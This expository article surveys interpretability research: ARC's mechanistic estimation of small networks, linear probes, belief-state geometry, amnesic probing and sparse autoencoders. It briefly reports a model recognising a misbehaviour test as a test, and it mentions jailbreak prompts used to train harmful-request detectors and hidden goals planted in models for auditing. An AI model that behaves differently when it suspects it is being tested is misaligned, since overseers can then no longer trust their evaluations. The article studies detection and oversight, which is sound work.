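Network A, which computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, is small enough to show the difference. Suppose both inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and we want the average output. We can estimate it by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, which takes about 7,300 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.01. We can also calculate it without running the network. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. If $z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and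 standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $\max(0, z)$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Each neuron therefore averages 0.564, and the output averages 1.128.

A mechanistic estimate can also be very poor. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, made without looking at its weights.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* describes the distinction between mechanistic estimation and sampling as one between deductive and inductive reasoning. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator can count those 100 inputs, but must assume 0 for the rest until there is a reason to expect something else. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026),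 also from ARC, applies the same rule inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume from this that they are correlated in general. This rule excludes a lot of ordinary interpretability research, which starts by looking at activations on examples.

### Counting surprise

ARC measures the completeness of an explanation with surprise accounting, which adds two quantities:

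$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

Both quantities are measured in bits. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The first quantity counts everything the explanation had to take into account that could have been otherwise.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through the example of a circuit with eight on-off inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs using AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate joins the halves. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations.

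| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. An OR gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so noting the gate takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise of the outputs by almost 150 bits. At first, the pattern of NOT gates reduces the surprise by barely more than the number of bits needed to describe it. But combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always true.

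ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. That number is roughly how surprising it would be for randomly chosen weights to do as well. Once the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The number of bits depends on which alternatives are allowed. The final OR gate adds 1 bit because the example allows only AND and OR in that place, with equal probability. If four kinds of gate had been equally likely, it would have added 2 bits. Nobody has found a principled way to choose the alternatives for a neural network, so surprise accounting does not fully pass the test of invariance.

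### Competing with sampling

ARC's more practical test compares an estimate's error with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random runs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as 10,000 runs should be at least that accurate.

ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. For any network $M$ there should be an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the list of weights, and an estimator $G$ that takes about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and satisfies

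$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\pi, c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_x M(c,x)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random values of $x$. The other part of the input, $c$, is chosen at random, and each value of $c$ gives a different question that the explanation has to help answer. This prevents the explanation from just containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question.

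Rare events are the main reason to want such estimates. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

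### Three networks that find the second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on AlgZoo's recurrent neural networks, which read a list one number at a time. After each number $x_t$, the network updates the values of its neurons:

$$h_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\bigr).$$

The network uses the same weights at every step. After the last number, another set of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The numbers in the list come from a normal distribution.

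| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Wrong about 1 time in 13,000 | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

**Two neurons.** The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so this network only has to find the sign of $x_0 - x_1$. ARC first rescaled the neurons to make the input weights 1 and −1, which doesn't change what the network computes and so adds no bits. The difference between the two scores then has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, with positive coefficients that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane.

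In four of these regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the answer should switch. The coefficients there are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network switches very slightly off the line. It is wrong in the sliver between the correct line and its own, which covers $1/(2\pi \times 2048)$ of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate with similar precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

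The explanation takes about 40 bits: 10 for the signs of the parameters, 4 for whether each recurrent weight has magnitude greater than 1, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the near-equality of coefficients in the other two. ARC finds it plausible that this matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The analysis also yields a perfect version of the network with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Its neurons end up holding $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$, the same two quantities as in network A.

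**Four neurons.** Going through every region becomes impractical for longer lists because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. They made two estimates of its accuracy, one needing less computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand the network by the standard of surprise accounting, but they learned enough to build by hand a network that is right 99.99% of the time.

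**Sixteen neurons.** Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job and found five. This is approximately what they hold after the network has read 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4:

| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 1.5 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum minus the latest number | 1.1 |
| 6 | The same, but ignoring the number one step back (0.9) | 1.1 |
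| 1 | The same, but ignoring the number two steps back (1.5) | 0.5 |

Ignoring 0.9 makes no difference, while ignoring 1.5 lowers the result by 0.6. So 1.5 must be the largest number, and the second-largest is 0.6 below it. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that does this for all ten positions with 99% accuracy.

This account is appealing, and the weights of those five neurons support it well. But most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors add up. As a result, the account does not provide an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC has made this an open challenge and says that even matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. Because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck, ARC suggests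 testing any method on many copies with noise added to the weights.

### Progress up to August 2026

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of several people who took up the challenge, found that the signals reaching neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 depend mainly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and on how long ago the largest one arrived. A simple formula explained 99.2% of the variance in these signals, but it did not explain how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number, which is the answer the task requires.

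Martin Keane studied that position. In Keane's description, the neurons' values follow a spiral over time, and the angle they reach at the end of the list encodes the position. A smaller shift depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced the accuracy. ARC's researchers replied that Keane was getting close, but would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then broke the network down into a series of linear steps for each pair of positions, which is progress towards estimating the network's accuracy.

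A much stronger claim appeared in a comment on Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*. The commenter says that a tool called ATLAS explains all the errors of the 432-parameter network, and that the network fails only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close together. The calculated accuracy, 0.953019, agrees with the sampled accuracy to all six digits. I am wary of this agreement because sampling alone would need more than 100 billion runs to be that precise. If the commenter used fewer, the calculation may have sorted the errors found in the same sample, which would not be a mechanistic estimate. The code is private, so outsiders cannot check.

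Christiano wrote in the same discussion that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably meant explaining them with general methods, since ARC had already explained the smallest networks by hand. ARC wants algorithms that find explanations automatically and scale to large models.

The best result so far is for untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation for network A to many layers. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations in each layer, using averages, covariances and higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution is from normal. For networks with four middle layers of 256 neurons,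 it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and the method would need some kind of explanation to identify which ones to track. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the next step to be much harder. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be harder than ordinary ones even when their weights are random, because reusing the same weights can create structure. Both concerns apply to the networks that find the second-largest number, which are trained and recurrent.

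In a talk on 31 August 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton still called the AlgZoo models "uninterpreted". In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) called estimates that compete with sampling a "practical intermediate target" on the way to complete understanding.

### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a related standard. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and proved a lower bound on each network's accuracy. An explanation counts as better if it allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

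The transformers have a single attention head and no MLP. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the head copies whatever it attends to. The transformers therefore usually output the largest number. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different extents.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
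|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and ignore the order of the numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points, which is good evidence that the explanation captures something real. The third is another 16 times shorter but loses a lot more, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. The leftover parts of the weights look like noise and do little harm in practice. But unless someone can show how the noise in different parts combines, the proof has to allow for the most damaging combination, and the loss grows with every part added.

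ARC supported this work but concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, although a tenth is clearly the best guess. Heuristic explanations allow such guesses by treating the unexplained parts as random until someone points out a pattern. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) applied this approach to the task of finding the largest number, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if the network contains a pattern that nobody has noticed. A proven bound cannot fail in this way, which matters if the concern is that a model has hidden behavior.

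### Does a good estimate amount to understanding?

ARC's explanations need not help a person understand the network. They are meant to serve as input to an algorithm, so they could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable. Most people would expect an explanation to help them understand, and Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, acknowledged that "explanation" may be a poor word for what ARC produces. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

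A commenter on Christiano's post asked what such an explanation would look like for a chess program, and whether one could find the rules of chess in it. Christiano replied that it would not teach a person the rules, but it should predict how often the program wins from a given position more efficiently than playing the games would. The estimate should be lower for positions where the program deliberately plays badly, even though the explanation would not contain the word "trying".

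The argument for this standard is that an explanation cannot meet it just by being appealing. The account of the five neurons in the 432-parameter network is easy to follow and probably true, and many interpretability papers would have ended with it. Trying to estimate the network's accuracy from that account shows how much is missing. Hilton also prefers this test to counting bits of surprise because it checks whether an explanation is useful, and it is unclear what an explanation is good for if it cannot help to make such estimates.

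I find this convincing as a test of completeness, but it does not replace ordinary understanding. An engineer who wants to repair a network, or recognise the same mechanism in another one, needs to know what the parts do. The test also does not guarantee a unique explanation, because two quite different explanations could give equally accurate estimates. And it applies only to questions that someone can state as an average over a defined set of inputs, such as how accurate a network is on random lists. To apply it to whether a language model represents a sentence as false, someone would first have to specify what to measure.

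## Linear probes: measuring a quantity chosen in advance

A linear probe is a simple rule that estimates one quantity from a network's activations. It is the usual tool when a researcher has chosen in advance what to look for, such as whether a language model represents a sentence as false. The researcher collects examples with known answers, records the activations they produce, and fits the rule to predict the answers from the activations.

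The rule multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

$$s = w \cdot a + c .$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and we record them on four sentences.

| Sentence | Activations | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3, 1 | 4 |
| True | 2, 2 | 1 |
| False | 1, 3 | −2 |
| False | 0, 2 | −3 |

An easy way to find the weights is to subtract the average activations for the false sentences, (0.5, 2.5), from the average for the true ones, (2.5, 1.5), which gives (2, −1). A constant of −1 puts zero halfway between the two averages, so the probe is $s = 2a_1 - a_2 - 1$. A new sentence with activations (2, 1) gets a score of 2, so the probe classifies it as true. Logistic regression, a more common method, turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 2 becomes 0.88. It adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known answers as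 well as possible.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

For most properties, nobody can say in advance what a network's representation should look like, but Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied a case where theory predicts it in detail. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The best possible predictor of such a sequence tracks the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

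One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. Its three hidden states are "about to emit the 0", "about to emit the 1" and "about to emit the random digit". Before any tokens appear, each has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 0, it was either the fixed 0 or a random digit that happened to be 0, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely. The fixed 1 therefore comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also 0, only one possibility remains, and the next token must be 1. In general, the belief $\eta$ changes after token $x$ to

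$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another. Dividing by the bottom line makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to fit a probe that predicts each of the three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream. The resulting points closely matched the predicted fractal.

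A regression with 64 inputs is flexible, so it might have produced the shape by itself. To check, they fitted it on 20% of the sequences, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs, so that the target was the same fractal but each sequence was paired with the wrong point. The regression then placed every sequence near the centre of the triangle.

Belief states contain more than a prediction of the next token. In the repeating example, the sequences 01 and 10 lead to different beliefs, but both make the next token equally likely to be 0 or 1. A transformer trained only to predict the next token might ignore such differences. Shai and colleagues tested this on a process that emits two random digits and then their XOR. Distances between points in the transformer matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between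 next-token predictions (0.31). For this process, the regression failed on each layer alone and worked only on all the layers together. A transformer can also solve the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, as someone has shown by building one by hand.

Later work explained some deviations from the theory and extended it to more complicated data. The exact update handles one token at a time, while attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) worked out how this difference changes the geometry, and correctly predicted the networks' attention patterns and the shapes in the residual stream.

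Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Tracking each process separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, compared with $3^5 - 1 = 242$ for tracking every combination of hidden states. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the networks' activations, and linear regression recovered the predicted pattern for each process. When the processes were not fully independent, tracking them separately made predictions worse, but the networks still began by doing so and added dimensions later.

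Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so there are no correct beliefs to fit a probe to. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large language models for groups of activations with a suitable shape. Such a shape can be misleading because it also appears when several features each cover a different range of one variable. Both prediction and intervention supported only one group, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

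### Information that is present and information that is used

The 2024 experiments show that the transformers represent belief states. Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the transformers use these representations to update their beliefs.

A network, like the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, can contain information that it doesn't use. After network A adds its result to the stream, leaving (1, 0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) can still read the first input perfectly. But if the rest of the model uses only the third slot, changing the first slot doesn't affect the output.

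A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property it was meant to measure. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that instead detects how common a word is. Brain research has the same problem. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

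Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing for use by deleting the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. The simplest deletion subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

In the example with four sentences, this moves the true ones to (1, 2) and (1.2, 2.4) and the false ones to (1.4, 2.8) and (0.8, 1.6). Both groups now have the same average, (1.1, 2.2), and no linear probe can separate them. With real activations, a second probe can often detect the property in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues kept training probes and deleting their directions until no probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer.

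They applied this to the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it could still predict words.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
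| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected where phrases start and end, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the model depended on the property. The deletion affected only later computation, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

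The result for parts of speech was exaggerated. The original experiment deleted that property by removing 264 of the 768 dimensions, which is bound to destroy other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. One of these methods removes a single direction for each part of speech, calculated from averages as in the four-sentence example. Word prediction then fell from 94% to 87%, while deleting the same number of random directions barely changed it. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but the original experiment made them look several times more important than this one does. When they reran the original method with a finer set of 45 parts of speech, it failed its control, since deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the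 property.

A probe can also combine directions that the model uses with others that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the probe into latents, the parts into which a sparse autoencoder divides activations. Only two of the 16 latents that the probe weighted most heavily were also among the 16 that most affected the model's answer.

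Removing latents that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% of the answers when 16 were removed and 27% when 54 were removed. Removing latents that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to choose the latents, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 9%. The changed answers were no more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "true" to "false" and only 4 switched the other way, regardless of which answer was correct.

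A probe can also miss information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the parts of the image containing objects, but patching those parts changed the network's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same parts, but patching them did not change the answer, so a researcher who relied on probes alone would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layer.

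### Probes and sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but it is still a good warning. Similarly, a company that wants to detect harmful requests mainly needs a detector that keeps working when people phrase them in new ways.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of detector for this task, an ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and a probe restricted to one or a few latents of a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second to do better on unfamiliar data. If the latents correspond to the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should rely on the relevant ones and not on accidental patterns in the training examples.

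The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a text in capitals.

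The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A single latent could not fit the training set well. Probes with about 20 latents fit it well and performed well on familiar test data, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, even a perfect autoencoder would not have a latent for it, while a linear probe could combine many weaker clues.

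Although the linear probe outperformed it, the autoencoder helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of its best latents for separating the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed this before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result.

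Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising basketball players to identifying front-page headlines. They asked whether a practitioner who tries several methods and picks the one that does best on validation data would get better results on new data if sparse autoencoders were among the options.

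With plenty of training data, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would be slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half of the examples. They found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

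On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Someone who looked only at English examples would have called it a "living room" latent, although it depends on the language as well as the meaning.

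Some apparent successes disappeared when the comparison was fairer. Earlier researchers had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 tasks, and they won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, this fell to 8.7%. The researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

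Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what these experiments show about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even perfectly dividing a model's activations into understandable concepts might not lead to better detectors, because a detector based on few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. The DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap suggests the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Several other disappointing results had also led them to change their priorities.

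Another commenter in the same discussion raised a problem that applies to every probe. A probe is trained to detect the researcher's concept, but the model may have a slightly different one. The model's version of "harmful intent" might match human labels less closely but better predict what the model will refuse. The DeepMind comparison could not have shown this, because it tested only the match with human labels.

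### Should a practical task decide?

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that DeepMind's interpretability team had spent the first half of 2024 improving the technical scores of sparse autoencoders and had learned little about whether they were useful. The team learned much more by testing them on tasks. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but performed worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

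Nanda therefore recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a task on current models that tracks it, and using whatever method does best. The leading example is a misbehaviour test that had stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognised it as a test. Anthropic researchers made the test usable again by subtracting the difference between the activations on two kinds of prompt, a calculation as simple as the one for the four sentences.

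The main objection is that a method can score well without anyone understanding the model better. DeepMind's own probe, for example, detects harmful intent almost perfectly but does not explain how the model recognises it. Critics worry that interpretability researchers will have to compete with methods that don't try to explain anything. Projects would then continue if they raised a score, whether or not they taught anyone something about the model.

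Defenders reply that a task can test understanding directly. For example, one team can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another team to find it, or the task can be to predict what an intervention will do. Defenders agree that any single task can mislead, since a lie detector that recognises only open admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

This is a good answer, but it makes the pragmatic position less distinctive. If a correct prediction is enough, the fractal in the residual stream and the Alignment Research Center's tests on tiny networks would both count as successes, although the fractal has no practical use so far. The remaining dispute is mostly about which tasks deserve the effort and how soon a project should have to show results.

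The other major objection is that the most important discoveries are hard to justify in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have named the practical tasks their theories would improve. Defenders of the pragmatic approach accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already prefer to. Nanda suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for an objective task that confirms the findings, and trying something else if there isn't one. Two weeks may be reasonable for investigating strange behaviour in a language model, but it seems far too short for developing a new theory.

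Simple probes also have a limit that better scores would not reveal. A probe needs examples that separate the property from everything that usually accompanies it. Marks compares a model that gives people its own best answer with one that gives them the answer they already believe. The two behave the same whenever people are right, and when people are wrong without knowing it, nobody can supply the correct label. Marks thinks much of interpretability's value lies in such cases. Another researcher doubted that they would come up often, because the effort put into interpretability could instead go toward creating the missing examples.

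In late 2026 researchers still disagreed about the place of probes in mechanistic interpretability. The November survey by Barez and colleagues does not count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability, but accepts studies that confirm a probe's direction with interventions. Hu and colleagues, writing the same month, also want researchers to change the decoded information and check that later computations change as expected. This check is optional for a pragmatist who only needs a reliable alarm, but necessary for someone who wants to use the probe's direction to control the model, as the truth probe on Gemma shows. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in Qwen3 14B. A linear rule could often identify a word's broader category, but changing the activations along the directions the paper found only weakly controlled the model's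 predictions.

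## Sparse autoencoders: whether features are the basic units

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a property in advance, as they must for a probe, and interpret its latents afterwards. From 2023, many researchers hoped that latents were the basic units of a network's computation. Later experiments have mostly provided evidence against this, although latents are still useful.

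### More features than neurons

Neurons were the first candidates for basic units. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, so we can infer little about the input when one of these is active. The standard explanation is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

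Take a layer with two neurons, whose values can be negative, and three features with directions 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.866).$$

If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the neurons have the values (−1, 1.732). Linear probes that use the three directions as their weights give −1, 2 and −1, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves the correct strengths, 0, 2 and 0. The first neuron alone can't identify the feature, because the third feature could also give it the value −1. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, the probes give only 0.5 for each. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

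### How an autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which gives each latent a strength, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from those strengths. For a list of activations $x$,

$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $f$ contains the strengths, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights and biases on activations from a large amount of text to lower the loss

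$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The directions must be fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, the same kind of rescaling that spoils flatness as a measure. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ strongest latents.

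In the example, a perfect encoder would use $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as its weights, with all biases at zero. It would turn (−1, 1.732) into the strengths (0, 2, 0). The decoder would then multiply $d_2$ by 2 and return the original values. The loss would be 0 + 2λ.

The first results on language models were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic researchers found latents that were easy to interpret, including one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In 2024 they strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept mentioning the bridge. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that up to 90% of the latents in very large autoencoders may never activate, and that OpenAI's training method cut this to 7%. The review also points out that even an active latent need not match a feature of the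 model.

Some researchers hoped to go further and list every feature in a model. A complete list might let them check, for example, that a model will never lie. For such a list, the latents would have to be what *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls canonical, meaning unique, complete, and atomic (not divisible into simpler parts).

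### Dictionaries of different sizes

An autoencoder's latents form its dictionary, and the researcher chooses their number. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they looked for the closest match in a smaller one. They measured closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and counted a latent as unmatched if its highest similarity was below 0.7.

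They then moved latents from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching. Adding an unmatched latent to the smaller dictionary usually lowered its reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing some information. Adding a matched latent usually raised the error because the combined dictionary represented the same information twice, so matched latents had to replace their counterparts instead.

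Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no match in the dictionary with 768. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, error was 0.59 higher than usual for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one. Going from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still reduced the error, from 1.21 to 1.14, so there was no sign that the dictionary was complete.

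A second experiment tested whether latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 directions in one dictionary from 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The simpler directions also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

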